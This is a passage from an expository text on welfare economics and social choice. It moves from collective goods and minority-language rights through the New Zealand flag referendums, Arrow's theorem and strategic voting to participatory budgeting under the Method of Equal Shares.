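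Taylor describes another kind of irreducible good, which consists in a shared understanding. His example is friendship. Two friends value their friendship together, and each knows that the other does, whereas two strangers who love the same poem each have a good of their own and needn't know about each other. For a relationship to be a friendship, its goodness has to be "the object of shared understanding" (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay, 2016, *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective*). French can also be a good of this kind if Quebecers regard it as something they are keeping alive together, as well as a convenient way to communicate.

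Vuille proposes a test for both of Taylor's kinds. When four friends hire a car for a holiday, we can say that the car is good for each of them or that it is good for the group. The good is irreducibly social only if the second description adds something to the first. Vuille concludes that neither kind passes, and suggests a weaker definition, which covers things that can be good for one person only if they are also good for others, such as friendship, love, parties and sporting contests. A party is no fun for a guest if everyone else is bored. That is true and important, but a welfarist can accept it, because it describes how people's benefits depend on one another.

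Emilio (2022), in *The Singular Plurality of Social Goods*, defends irreducible goods by appealing to "we-intentions", the intentions people have when they act as members of a group. Such intentions may explain how a choir sings together, but they don't settle whether the singing could be good if it were good for none of the singers or listeners.

### Can one person have a right to a language?

Suppose Léa, who lives in Montreal, wants French to survive there. Three philosophers writing in the 1980s concluded that no individual can have a right to a good like the survival of a language, but for different reasons.

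Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when one of her interests is a sufficient reason to put other people under a duty. He defined collective goods as public goods whose benefits nobody could, even in principle, give to some people and withhold from others. A tolerant society is one of his examples. Sustaining such a good restricts the lives of most of the population, and Raz doubted that one person's interest could ever justify that. Léa's interest can't justify telling millions of parents where to send their children to school, but the interests of millions of people like her might, and in that case the right belongs to the group. This is close to adding up individual interests, since the group has no interest in French beyond those of its members.

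Jeremy Waldron called a good communal if we can explain why it is desirable only by describing what it is worth to everyone together. The conviviality of a party is an example, because we can't describe one guest's enjoyment without mentioning that the others are enjoying themselves too. For this reason, and not because of the size of the burden, Waldron concluded that there is no point in claiming such a good as any one person's right, although a community might claim it.

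Denise Réaume described participatory goods, which people can produce only together and whose value lies in taking part. She thought Raz's argument put too much weight on the burden to other people. Even if keeping French alive placed almost no burden on them, Léa couldn't have an individual right to it, because she can't enjoy a living language as an individual. The right would have to belong to the speakers as a group.

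Réaume's argument seems too quick. Léa can't play a duet alone, but the enjoyment she gets from playing it is still hers, and it could give someone else a reason to act. Raz's explanation is better because it shows why the number of people matters. It also allows for individual rights connected with the language, such as a right to speak French in court or to attend a French school. Individuals can have rights against protective measures too. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down an earlier Quebec rule that allowed only French on shop signs, because it violated freedom of expression.

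### Goods for which nobody competes

Long before this debate, the Oxford philosopher T. H. Green looked for a good that people could share without competing for it. In *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883) he argued that this good is the will to be good, since nobody becomes less virtuous because a neighbour becomes more so. Pleasures and possessions can't be truly common goods, he argued, because one person can gain them at another's expense. If the will to be good were the only good, Spencer's question about how to share out happiness would not arise.

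Sidgwick objected that Green used two different ideas of the good. Sometimes it was virtue alone, and sometimes it included developing one's talents in art and science. Virtue may involve no competition, but painters need studios and scientists need laboratories, and money spent on training one person cannot be spent on training another. But if virtue is the only good, it is hard to explain why a generous man acts virtuously when he gives up his dinner so that someone else can eat.

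Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, raised a similar doubt about Spinoza. Spinoza had held that rational people don't come into conflict, since one person's knowledge takes nothing from another's. Broad agreed that people can share knowledge without dividing it, but he called talk of goods that everyone could enjoy together to the highest degree "moonshine". He argued that philosophers need food, warmth, leisure and a long education, and that other people have to do the work that provides these, which limits their own intellectual development.

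His point applies to French, because Léa leaves no less of it for anyone else when she speaks it. But an hour of school in French is an hour that a child doesn't spend learning in English or Cree, and somebody has to pay the teacher. This makes the upkeep of the language a competitive good, but not the language itself, so someone still has to decide how much upkeep to pay for.

### The welfarist reply

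A good can need a group to exist and still matter only because of how it affects individuals. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, start from a condition they call minimal individual goodness, under which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Without this condition, they argue, we might recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and perhaps harm everybody.

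This condition implies Pareto indifference, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Suppose Quebec must choose between a language programme and a hospital. Now imagine two more outcomes, one matching the programme and the other matching the hospital in how well off each person is, but with other facts changed, such as whether French survives. Pareto indifference makes each new outcome as good as the one it matches, so the new pair must rank in the same order as the original pair. Once we know how well off each person is, the survival of French can't change the decision.

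To turn this into a theorem, Blackorby and colleagues add two conditions. The ranking must cover every possible combination of welfare and other facts, and the order of any two outcomes must depend only on information about those two. Together with Pareto indifference, these conditions imply that only welfare counts. As with Harsanyi's theorem, reaching the dictum also requires anonymity. By itself, their version of anonymity forbids only favouring a person because of who he is, so we may still consider whether someone is hardworking or likes classical music. Combined with the other conditions, it means that everyone's welfare counts alike.

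Taylor's supporters can reject Pareto indifference, so the theorem doesn't refute them. But it shows they have to accept that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone.

Welfarists also have to accept that welfare is more than pleasure or getting what one happens to want. Otherwise, their theory would miss much of what people lose when a language dies. Blackorby and colleagues therefore insist on a comprehensive account of well-being over a whole life. One account they favour is the philosopher James Griffin's list, which includes understanding, accomplishment and good human relationships as well as enjoyment. On such an account, a grandmother who can't talk to her grandson has lost something important even if she never complains.

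### Two versions of an island

An island has a thousand inhabitants. In one version of the case, they speak the island's old language. In the other, the same people speak English because their grandparents gave the old language up. Each person is exactly as well off in both versions, at 70 on a scale that covers everything that makes a life go well. Is the version with the old language better?

A welfarist has to say no. Many people will feel that something has been lost, and a welfarist can try to explain the feeling away. Blackorby and colleagues do this with an example from Sen. A transfer of food raises a poor man's welfare from 40 to 70 and lowers a rich man's from 100 to 80. In another outcome, the poor man gets no food but tortures the rich man, and because he is a sadist, they end up at the same 70 and 80. Pareto indifference implies that the two outcomes are equally good, which seems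 monstrous. They reply that our intuition rests on what we know about real torture, which does terrible and lasting harm and is no substitute for food.

The same reply is weaker for the island. Knowing that the loss of a language is often painful for those who live through it may influence our judgement. But their grandchildren could plausibly live just as well in English. Many people in Ireland know only the Irish they learned at school, and this doesn't seem to make them worse off than their neighbours in England. Someone who still thinks the English-speaking island is worse probably believes that a language has value of its own.

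That belief can commit us to preferring an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose the old language adds 500 points to the value of the island, beyond anyone's welfare. The island that kept it then scores 70,500. If everyone on the English-speaking island were slightly better off, at 70.4, that island would score only 70,400, so we would have to prefer the island that kept the old language. A smaller bonus would lead to the same problem, because a small enough loss for everyone would still add up to less than the bonus.

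Someone could avoid this by using the language only to break ties, as Sidgwick used equality. The language would then never justify making everyone worse off, but it would rarely affect a decision.

Welfarists can also make things too easy for themselves by adding "speaking the language of one's ancestors" to the list of things that make a life go well, and then denying that the islanders are equally well off. If they add an item every time someone describes a loss, no example could count against them. A reasonable limit is that an item has to make a difference to how somebody's life goes. An islander who feels cut off from her great-grandfather's letters has lost something. It is less plausible that her neighbour, who has never wondered what anyone spoke before English, is worse off in the same way.

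With that limit, the welfarist has the stronger case, because the count already includes everything that anyone on the island misses, and nobody suffers the loss that remains.

The example resembles Quebec more than it seems to. Taylor later argued in "The Politics of Recognition" (1992) that Quebec's laws are meant to serve current French speakers and also to ensure that future generations speak French. If Léa's great-grandchildren would live equally well in English, their own welfare gives no reason to prefer that they grow up speaking French. That leaves Léa's hope that they will, which a welfarist can count if its fulfillment makes her life go better. But the welfarist must also count Minh, an immigrant who wants to send his son to an English school and can't.

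### Who should pay

In 1959, the economist Richard Musgrave used the term "merit goods" for goods that a government provides because people ought to have them, whatever they would choose for themselves. His examples included school lunches and housing for the poor. Desmarais-Tremblay traces the objections to this idea, including one from Musgrave's former student Charles McLure, who argued that such goods have no place in a theory based on individual preferences. Musgrave later suggested that people may support historic sites or the arts out of concern for their community, even when this goes against their own preferences.

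French schooling could be a merit good, but it need not be. In the example of the 100 families, the law gives everyone an outcome they prefer. It overrides Minh's preference only if he would still choose English after considering what everyone else would do.

If only some taxpayers value a good, a natural compromise is to give each group a share of the budget in proportion to its size. Ferdman (2017), in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters*, points out that this can leave small groups with nothing useful. Suppose a town of 10,000 people sets aside £10 a head for culture, and 200 of them speak a language that will die out without a school costing £30,000. Their share is only £2,000, so the language dies out even though each speaker has been allotted the same amount as everyone else.

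The majority could give the minority more, but Ferdman sees a danger in doing so simply because the minority is small. Suppose its members' purpose in life is to count blades of grass, a case she borrows from John Rawls, and their lawns are very expensive to maintain. If being a small group with a costly wish is enough to justify extra support, everyone else has to pay for the lawns. If people are responsible for their own costly wishes, as Dworkin argued about a taste for champagne, the town owes nothing extra for the lawns, but it also owes nothing extra for a library or a language.

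Ferdman would let the state consider whether a good is valuable in itself, for three reasons. First, people can't want what they have never encountered. She describes a Chicago choir for 3,000 children, most of them poor, who would not otherwise have known what singing together could offer them. If such things disappear, future taxpayers won't ask for them, and a count of preferences won't record the loss. Second, some things are a shared inheritance. She imagines Disney offering to buy Stonehenge and move it to California for a price that would greatly reduce inequality in Britain, and thinks the British would have reason to refuse. She views languages similarly, citing Réaume's later argument that a language is a human achievement built up over generations. Third, public goods attract people who didn't ask for them, as when someone enters a library to get out of the rain and leaves with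 a book.

Two of these reasons are compatible with welfarism. The choir and the library matter because of what they add to people's lives, and Ferdman's list of things with intrinsic value (knowledge, achievement, loving relationships, virtue and pleasure) resembles Griffin's. She mainly objects to counting only what people currently want. The argument from inheritance goes further, because it could apply even if the money from Disney would do the British more good than the stones.

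Many liberals object that the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Michael Kessler, to whom Ferdman replies, accepts that great art has intrinsic value but denies that this alone obliges the state to pay for it. Friendships and happy relationships are valuable too, but nobody expects the government to subsidise them. Minh might say the same about French. Ferdman answers that the state can still provide the clubs, libraries and festivals where people make friends.

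Neutrality is also harder to achieve with languages than with art. A government can decline to fund opera, but it can't hold trials or teach children without using some language. If it uses only the most common one, it has already helped that language. The fairest alternative may be to support several languages even-handedly, but that would again leave the 200 speakers with their £2,000. Intrinsic value may explain why a language deserves more help than grass-counting, but it is hard to use it to choose between languages such as French and Cree, which are both human achievements built up over generations.

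Another way to decide is to give everyone's interests equal consideration. The 200 speakers need £28,000 more than their share, which would cost the other 9,800 people about £2.86 each. If the speakers would lose a great deal without the school, their losses could easily outweigh these small costs, even though each of the 9,800 also counts for one. But the cost per person is low only because there is one such group. If the town consisted of fifty groups of 200, each with its own language and £30,000 school, everyone would have to pay £150.

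## One national flag

A country normally has only one national flag, whereas a town with enough money can keep several languages alive. Everyone lives under the same flag, including people who voted against it, and it can't be divided among them. But the government can divide influence over the choice by giving everyone one vote.

New Zealand held two postal referendums in 2015 and 2016 on replacing its flag, which has the Union Jack in one corner. The public suggested 10,292 designs. An official panel cut these to 40 and then to four, and Parliament added a fifth, Red Peak, after a campaign on social media. Three of the five showed a silver fern, and two of those were the same design in different colours.

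The first referendum asked "If the New Zealand flag changes, which flag would you prefer?" Voters could rank as many of the five as they liked. The Electoral Commission's *2015 and 2016 Referendums on the New Zealand Flag Overview* explains the count. If no flag had half the first preferences, officials dropped the one with the fewest and passed each of its votes to that voter's next choice, repeating this until one flag had half the votes still in the count. The Electoral Commission's *First Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2015) gives these totals:

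| Flag | First preferences | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Fern (red, white and blue) | 580,241 | 655,466 |
| Fern (black, white and blue) | 559,587 | 670,790 |
| Red Peak | 122,152 | – |
| Fern (black and white) | 78,925 | – |
| Koru (a Māori spiral) | 52,710 | – |

The red, white and blue fern led on first preferences but lost by about 15,000 votes after transfers. About 67,000 voters had ranked neither finalist, so their votes did not count in the final round. Turnout was 49 per cent, and the Electoral Commission classed nearly a tenth of the ballot papers as informal because they gave no clear first preference.

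The current flag was not on that ballot. A veterans' association had wanted the government to ask first whether people wanted any change, and an opposition politician had presented a petition with 30,000 signatures asking for the same. New Zealanders had to wait until March 2016 to choose between the current flag and the winning fern. According to the Electoral Commission's *Official result of the second referendum on the New Zealand flag* (2016), they kept the current flag by 1,208,702 votes to 921,876, on a turnout of 68 per cent.

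As in the vote on the lamp, the ballots didn't record how much anyone cared, so nobody knows whether the fern's supporters cared on average a third more than their opponents. If they did, a new flag would have produced more welfare in total.

### Bentham's case for equal votes

Bentham also gave an argument for equal votes in the French essay of 1789 that begins with everyone's equal right to happiness. According to Guidi, Bentham assumed that everyone has an equal desire and capacity for happiness. Bentham wrote that if everyone were also equally good at judging what adds to happiness, finding the best form of government would only require giving each person a vote. He then discussed exceptions for children, the insane and, with some hesitation, women, based on doubts about their capacity to judge rather than their capacity for happiness.

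The argument does not account for how much each person has at stake in a particular decision. Nora and Pia may want happiness equally, but the lamp matters more to one than to the other. Such differences may even out over hundreds of decisions, which is one reason to aim for proportionality across them rather than equality in each. But a country rarely votes on its flag, so a voter who loses a great deal may never get anything in return.

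Suppose 100 voters are choosing between the old flag, a compromise that combines old and new symbols, and an entirely new design. The table shows how much welfare each voter would get from each flag, on a common scale.

| Flag | Each of 55 voters | Each of 45 voters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 0 | 5,500 |
| Compromise | 90 | 90 | 9,000 |
| New | 0 | 100 | 4,500 |

Under majority rule, Keep beats each of the other flags by 55 votes to 45. Compared with Compromise, Keep gives 55 people 10 more units of welfare each and the other 45 people 90 fewer each, so the gains total 550 and the losses 4,050. Anyone who gives equal weight to equal amounts of welfare should choose Compromise.

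Ranking the flags doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a points system in 1781. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Keep wins with 110 points, ahead of Compromise with 100 and New with 90. In effect, this treats everyone's second choice as halfway in value between their first and last. If Compromise were worth 50 to everyone, the sums would be 5,500, 5,000 and 4,500, in the same order as the Borda scores. But Compromise is worth 90 to everyone, and it has the highest sum whenever that value is above 55.

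The country could also draw one voter at random and adopt that person's favourite. Everyone would have the same one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding. Keep would have a 55 per cent chance of winning and New a 45 per cent chance, so the expected value would be 55 for each member of the larger group and 45 for each member of the smaller one. Both groups would do better with Compromise, which gives everyone 90 for certain. A lottery was easier to defend for the kidney, because no option would have nearly satisfied both Ana and Ben.

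Taking turns has the same drawback. If the country flew Keep for 55 per cent of the year and New for the rest, and people's welfare depended on how long each flag flew, the two groups would again average 55 and 45.

Majority rule, the Borda count and the random draw are all anonymous, so they give each person equal power. But they don't guarantee equal consideration, because all three can result in a large loss to one group for a small gain to another.

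When there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats the two options alike and responds to increased support. Kenneth May proved this in 1952, and *Social Aggregations and Distributional Ethics*, by Chakravarty, Mitra and Mutuswami, describes the theorem. It is a good argument for majority rule in New Zealand's second referendum if votes are all the information we have, but it doesn't help us decide among three flags.

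### Arrow's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda's, showed that majorities can contradict one another. Suppose there are three groups of equal size with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Keep | Compromise | New |
| Group B | Compromise | New | Keep |
| Group C | New | Keep | Compromise |

Two-thirds of voters prefer Keep to Compromise, two-thirds prefer Compromise to New, and two-thirds prefer New to Keep. Whichever flag the country adopts, a large majority would rather have one of the others.

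Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a ranking for society without such problems. He set five conditions:

1. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Society's ranking must cover all the options and be consistent, so that if Keep ranks above Compromise and Compromise above New, Keep ranks above New.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank it higher.
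4. Society's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preference always prevails whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

One way to prove this is to assume the first four conditions and show that they produce a dictator. Call a group *decisive* if society ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else prefers. The whole electorate is decisive by the third condition.

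The first step is to show that a group which gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group gets its way in ranking Keep above New. Its members rank Keep first, New second and Compromise third, while everyone else ranks New first. Society puts Keep above New because the group gets its way, and New above Compromise because everyone agrees. To be consistent, it must put Keep above Compromise. The people outside the group could rank those two flags either way, so by independence their views on that pair can't matter. The same reasoning extends the group's power to the other pairs.

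The second step is to shrink the group. We split any decisive group into A and B, call everyone else C, and give them the rankings in Condorcet's example. A and B both prefer Compromise to New, so society must rank Compromise above New. If society ranks Keep at least as high as Compromise, it must also rank Keep above New, which only A wants. If it ranks Compromise above Keep, only B wants that. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else, so it is decisive by the first step. We can repeat this until the group has only one member, who is a dictator.

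The Borda count escapes the theorem by violating independence. In the example with 100 voters, suppose the minority come to prefer Compromise to New, while everyone still ranks Keep and Compromise in the same order. Compromise now gets 145 points and beats Keep, which still has 110. The collective ranking of these two flags has reversed, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

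That may be a reasonable response to new evidence. Pearce (2021) argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* that independence is the condition we should give up, because rankings are only clues to how people's lives would go. He imagines choosing between x and y for five small children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so he would choose x. He then learns that x would give the four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but the fifth child would die of an illness that y would cure. He would switch to y at once, though none of the children's rankings has changed.

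Pearce concluded that someone who has only rankings should use whatever evidence the rankings give about the strength of people's preferences. If the minority move Compromise from second place to first, they may well have come to value it more. But as Sen observed in a passage Pearce quotes, the number of options ranked between two others is weak evidence of how differently a person values those two. There may be many options between two that the person values almost equally, and none between two that the person values very differently.

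The organisers of a vote can also create such clues. Suppose they add a second version of Compromise in a duller blue, which everyone ranks just below the original. With four flags, the Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Compromise now gets 200 points and Keep gets 165, so adding a flag that nobody ranks first has changed the winner. New Zealand's shortlist included two colour versions of one fern, so a points system could realistically face this problem.

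### Reasons to vote dishonestly

Voters can exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the original example, if eleven members of the minority pretend to prefer Compromise to New, they raise Compromise's score from 100 to 111, just above Keep's 110. Compromise then wins, and each of them gets 90 units of welfare instead of none.

The majority might try to prevent this by pretending to like Compromise least. If the whole minority has put Compromise first, the tactic works, and Keep wins with 110 points to New's 100. But if the minority has voted honestly, New wins with 145 points and the majority gets the flag it likes least. The result depends on how well people guess how others will vote, as well as on which flags they want.

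Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Suppose a rule always selects a single winner from three or more options, works for every combination of rankings, and lets each option win under at least one combination. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, as Chakravarty and colleagues explain. Under any other such rule, someone will sometimes have a reason to lie, though people won't necessarily lie in every election.

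New Zealand's second referendum offered only two options, so nobody could gain by voting for the flag they liked less. In the first, someone who wanted to keep the current flag had a reason to support the alternative most likely to lose to it, even if they thought it the ugliest of the five.

Asking for scores instead of rankings gives people another way to exaggerate. If the 55 voters in the example claimed that Compromise was worth nothing to them, its total would fall from 9,000 to 4,050, and Keep would win with 5,500.

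When one voter's ballot is drawn at random to decide the outcome, nobody gains by naming anything but their favourite, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. Gibbard later proved that if a lottery based on rankings never rewards lying and never selects an option when everyone prefers another, it must amount to drawing a voter, though some voters may have a better chance of being drawn than others.

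In the example, the random draw that guarantees honesty has an expected sum of 5,050, little more than half the welfare that Compromise would produce. Clarke's tax on the three neighbours also made honesty safe, but only by letting people back their preferences with money, which gives the rich more influence.

### What comparisons of welfare add

Arrow allowed his rules to use only individual rankings because, like many economists of the time, he thought comparing different people's utilities was meaningless. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, accepted voting for elections and committees but thought it a poor way to judge social welfare. People who don't vote have no direct effect on the result, and even if everyone votes, we can't learn from the ballots how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

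If each person's preferences are measured on their own scale, we can't tell whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. We might know that, for a member of the majority, Compromise is nine-tenths of the way from New to Keep, but we couldn't say whether the remaining tenth matters more or less than someone else's loss.

Rescaling people's numbers leaves their preferences the same, as it did for Ana, but it can change the sum. If Keep and New are the only options, Keep wins 5,500 to 4,500 on the original figures, but New wins 9,000 to 5,500 if we double the minority's values. Without a common scale, we have no reason to use one set of figures rather than the other. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when preferences have strengths but nobody can compare those strengths between people.

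Even rough comparisons between people can offer a way out. If we know only who is better or worse off than whom under each flag, we can use maximin, which satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. It selects Compromise because Keep and New each leave the worst-off voters at zero.

To rank the flags by their totals, we need to know how much one voter would gain or lose from a change of flag compared with her neighbour. We don't need to know whether she is happier than he is overall, because adding 50 to all of her figures raises every flag's total by 50 and leaves their order the same.

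Sen argued that these comparisons don't always have to be exact. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without measuring anyone's feelings precisely. In the flag example, Compromise has the highest total as long as one unit on the majority's scale is worth between one-eleventh and about 7.4 times as much as one unit on the minority's. Keep's lead over New is much less secure, because New would have the higher total if a unit on the majority's scale were worth 20 per cent less than one on the minority's.

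Better information can only help so much. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argued that the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues even when we can compare both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose. The information may also be hard to find. Sen warned against relying entirely on people's feelings, because those who have long been deprived may learn to want less. He preferred to look at people's resources and what they can do with them. This helps when comparing hospitals or schools, but a change of flag leaves most people's resources and abilities as they were, so their feelings about the flag are most of what there is to compare.

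### Giving everyone an equal range

If we can't find out how much the flag matters to each person, we might treat it as mattering equally to everyone. Relative utilitarianism does this by giving each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1, then adding up the scores. Everyone in the example already uses the whole range from 0 to 100, so we only need to divide by 100. The totals are 90 for Compromise, 55 for Keep and 45 for New.

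Rescaling people's values is common in computer science too. Researchers who study voting and the division of goods often assume that each person's values for all the options add up to one. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, asked why we should use such values when people's real utilities don't add up to one. One possible answer is Bentham's, that we should ignore differences we can't measure, but this is less convincing when we have some evidence about those differences.

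In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) started from Harsanyi's result that society should add up weighted utilities, and looked for conditions that would fix the weights. They pointed out that Arrow had also tacitly assumed that society's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. They obtained two versions of relative utilitarianism, one by relaxing this assumption and the other by relaxing independence.

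In the first version, we set each person's 0 and 1 by the worst and best options available. With only two options, this always gives the same result as a majority vote, because everyone scores one option at 1 and the other at 0 unless they are indifferent. In Pearce's example, four extra toys would therefore outweigh a child's life by four points to one.

In the second version, the scale also includes options that are possible but not currently available. Peitler and Schlag add four possibilities to Pearce's example. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. For all five children, death now scores 0, 1,001 toys score 1, and 1,000 toys score only slightly less than 1. Saving the fifth child scores almost 5, while letting her die scores 4.

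This gives the right answer only because someone included the right possibilities. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related approach for letting a planner justify almost any decision by choosing a convenient set of outcomes. Their second version limits this freedom by using the same set for every decision in a given setting, but someone still has to specify what that setting includes. A flag dispute looks important if the scale runs only from the worst flag to the best, but trivial if the scale also includes death.

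The scores can also depend on options that no sensible person would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow in 1951. Suppose Keep and New are the only options and Keep wins by 55 to 45. The organisers then add a striped flag. The majority dislike it so much that New falls halfway between it and Keep on their scale, and the minority place the striped flag halfway between Keep and New. Everybody prefers New to the striped flag.

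| Flag | Each of 55 voters | Each of 45 voters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| New | 0.5 | 1 | 72.5 |
| Stripes | 0 | 0.5 | 22.5 |

New now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about Keep or New. We can avoid this by removing every option that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody before we set the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* does much the same in its own measure. But if one voter liked the stripes best, the stripes would have to stay, and could still change how much everyone else's preferences count.

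Another method gives each person's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. We subtract each person's average from their scores, then divide by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended this method as a way to give people, or competing moral theories, an equal say. In the original flag example, the two groups' scores are equally spread, so Compromise still wins.

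The method can give different weights to losses that are equally bad. Suppose there are ten flags. Kate values nine at 100 and one at 0, while Tom values five at 100 and five at 0, including the one Kate dislikes. Kate's standard deviation is 30 and Tom's is 50, so her loss of 100 counts as about 3.3 and his as 2. This gives Kate more influence over the one choice she cares about, to make up for her indifference among the rest. But if the organisers add ten more flags, all of which Kate likes and half of which Tom likes, her loss counts as about 4.6 and his still counts as 2, even though the flag she dislikes is no worse for her than before.

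The economist Uzi Segal proposed a third way to set the weights in a 2000 article, "Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad". When people are dividing goods, a selfish dictator would take everything. Segal proposed choosing weights that would make society indifferent about who the dictator was. In the case of the trustee with £100 to divide between A and B, A would have a welfare of 20 with all the money, and B would have 10. To make these dictatorships equally bad, each unit of B's welfare must count twice as much as each unit of A's.

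The trustee would then divide the money equally. That may seem fair to B, but it departs from Mill's reading of the dictum. The 0-to-1 scale gives the same result, because it also treats getting everything as equally valuable to A and to B.

The idea works less well for a flag, because a dictator who chooses one may please many other people. In the original example, a dictator from the majority would choose Keep and one from the minority would choose New. For society to be indifferent between the two dictators, each minority voter must count about 1.2 times (55/45) as much as a majority voter. Compromise would still win with these weights. But if 99 people wanted Keep and one wanted New, that person would have to count as much as the other 99 together.

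When there are only two flags and each has at least one supporter, this method always produces a tie. In New Zealand's second referendum, it would have treated 921,876 votes for the fern as equal to 1,208,702 votes for the current flag.

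## A city budget spent on whole projects

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside some money, residents propose ways to spend it, and everyone votes on the proposals, which can include dozens of small projects. The city carries out each winning project whole. Kraków paid for its Wisława Szymborska Park this way. According to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025), Poland has more than half of Europe's schemes. Polish law requires every major city to run one.

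In most cities that put projects to a vote, residents tick the ones they approve of, and officials fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. Every tick counts the same, but a majority with similar tastes can control the whole budget.

### Giving each voter a share of the money

The Method of Equal Shares is meant to prevent that. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron, who study voting rules, first proposed it for electing committees, under the name Rule X. With Grzegorz Pierczyński they extended it to city budgets in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020). The version for simple approval ballots, as *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets it out, has six steps:

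1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. The money is virtual, and a voter's share can pay only for projects she approved.
2. Drop every project whose supporters don't have enough left between them to pay for it.
3. Split the cost of each remaining project as equally as possible among its supporters. Anyone who can't afford an equal part pays all she has left, and the others make up the difference.
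4. Recount the votes. A supporter who can pay the full amount counts as one vote, and a supporter who can pay only part of it counts as that fraction.
5. Fund the project with the highest count and subtract the payments.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no remaining project is affordable.

Suppose a park costs €250 and has five supporters, three with €43 left and two with €100. The three pay €43 each and the other two pay €60.50 each. Each of the three counts as 43/60.5, or about 0.71 of a vote, so the park has 4.13 votes instead of five.

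As with Lindahl's prices, only people who want a project pay for it. But everyone starts with the same amount, so Nora's income would not give her more influence than Pia has.

Suppose a city has 100 voters, a budget of 100, and twenty proposals that cost 10 each. Sixty voters approve only the ten sports projects, and forty approve only the ten arts projects. Each sports project has 60 votes and each arts project has 40, so under the usual rule the city funds all ten sports projects.

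Under Equal Shares, each voter has 1 to spend. A sports project costs each of its sixty supporters 1/6, so they can pay for six. An arts project costs each of its forty supporters 1/4, so they can pay for four.

| | Sports projects | Arts projects | Approvals satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Equal Shares | 6 | 4 | 520 |
| Maximin | 5 | 5 | 500 |

If every approved project adds one unit to a voter's welfare, anyone who gives equal weight to equal amounts of welfare should prefer the usual rule, which produces 600 units to Equal Shares' 520. Equal Shares instead divides influence equally. This doesn't make people equally well off, since a sports fan gets six projects and an arts lover gets four. Maximin, which maximizes the welfare of the worst-off voters, would fund five of each.

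But the tenth sports ground is probably worth less to a sports fan than the first. If each person's welfare rises with the square root of the number of approved projects they like, as it did with money in the trustee's case, total welfare is highest with seven sports projects and three arts projects. If it rises with the logarithm, total welfare is highest with six and four. A utilitarian can therefore favour a mixed budget without caring about fairness between groups, though the best mix depends on how quickly extra projects lose value.

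### Multiplying welfare instead of adding it

Adding up logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers. The product of everyone's welfare is called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used such a product in his theory of bargaining. If the city funds s sports projects and 10 − s arts projects, the product is

s^60 × (10 − s)^40

The logarithm of the product is 60 ln s + 40 ln(10 − s), which is highest when 60/s = 40/(10 − s), so s = 6. Moving one project in either direction lowers the product by more than 85 per cent. Under the usual rule the product is zero, because forty people get nothing.

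Nash welfare also avoids a difficulty that arose with the flags, because it doesn't require us to put different people's welfare on a common scale. Suppose an arts project means twice as much to each arts lover as a sports project means to each sports fan. An arts project then adds 80 to the sum and a sports project adds 60, so the sum is highest with ten arts projects and no sports projects. The product rises by the same factor, 2^40, for every possible budget, so six sports projects and four arts projects is still best.

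When we use the product, we have to decide what counts as having nothing. Adding 50 to all of one voter's figures can change which projects we choose, though it made no difference when we used the sum. For example, if each arts lover already gets the equivalent of two projects from a city theatre and we count that benefit, the product is highest with seven sports projects and three arts projects.

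### One expensive project

Suppose the sixty want a swimming pool, the forty want a concert hall, and each building costs 100. The pool's supporters have 60 between them and the hall's have 40, so Equal Shares funds neither. Cities don't want to leave the budget unspent, so they usually raise everyone's virtual share until the winning projects use up as much of the real budget as possible. The pool's supporters can pay for it once each has about 1.67, whereas the hall's supporters would need 2.50 each. The city builds the pool, and the forty get nothing, just as under the usual rule. Nash welfare can't rank the two buildings, because either one leaves some people with nothing, which makes the product zero.

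The forty could do better over several years. If the city faced a choice like this every year and let voters save what they didn't spend, the majority could pay for three buildings in five years and the minority for two. Drawing a voter at random each year would give the same result on average, but the minority might lose every draw.

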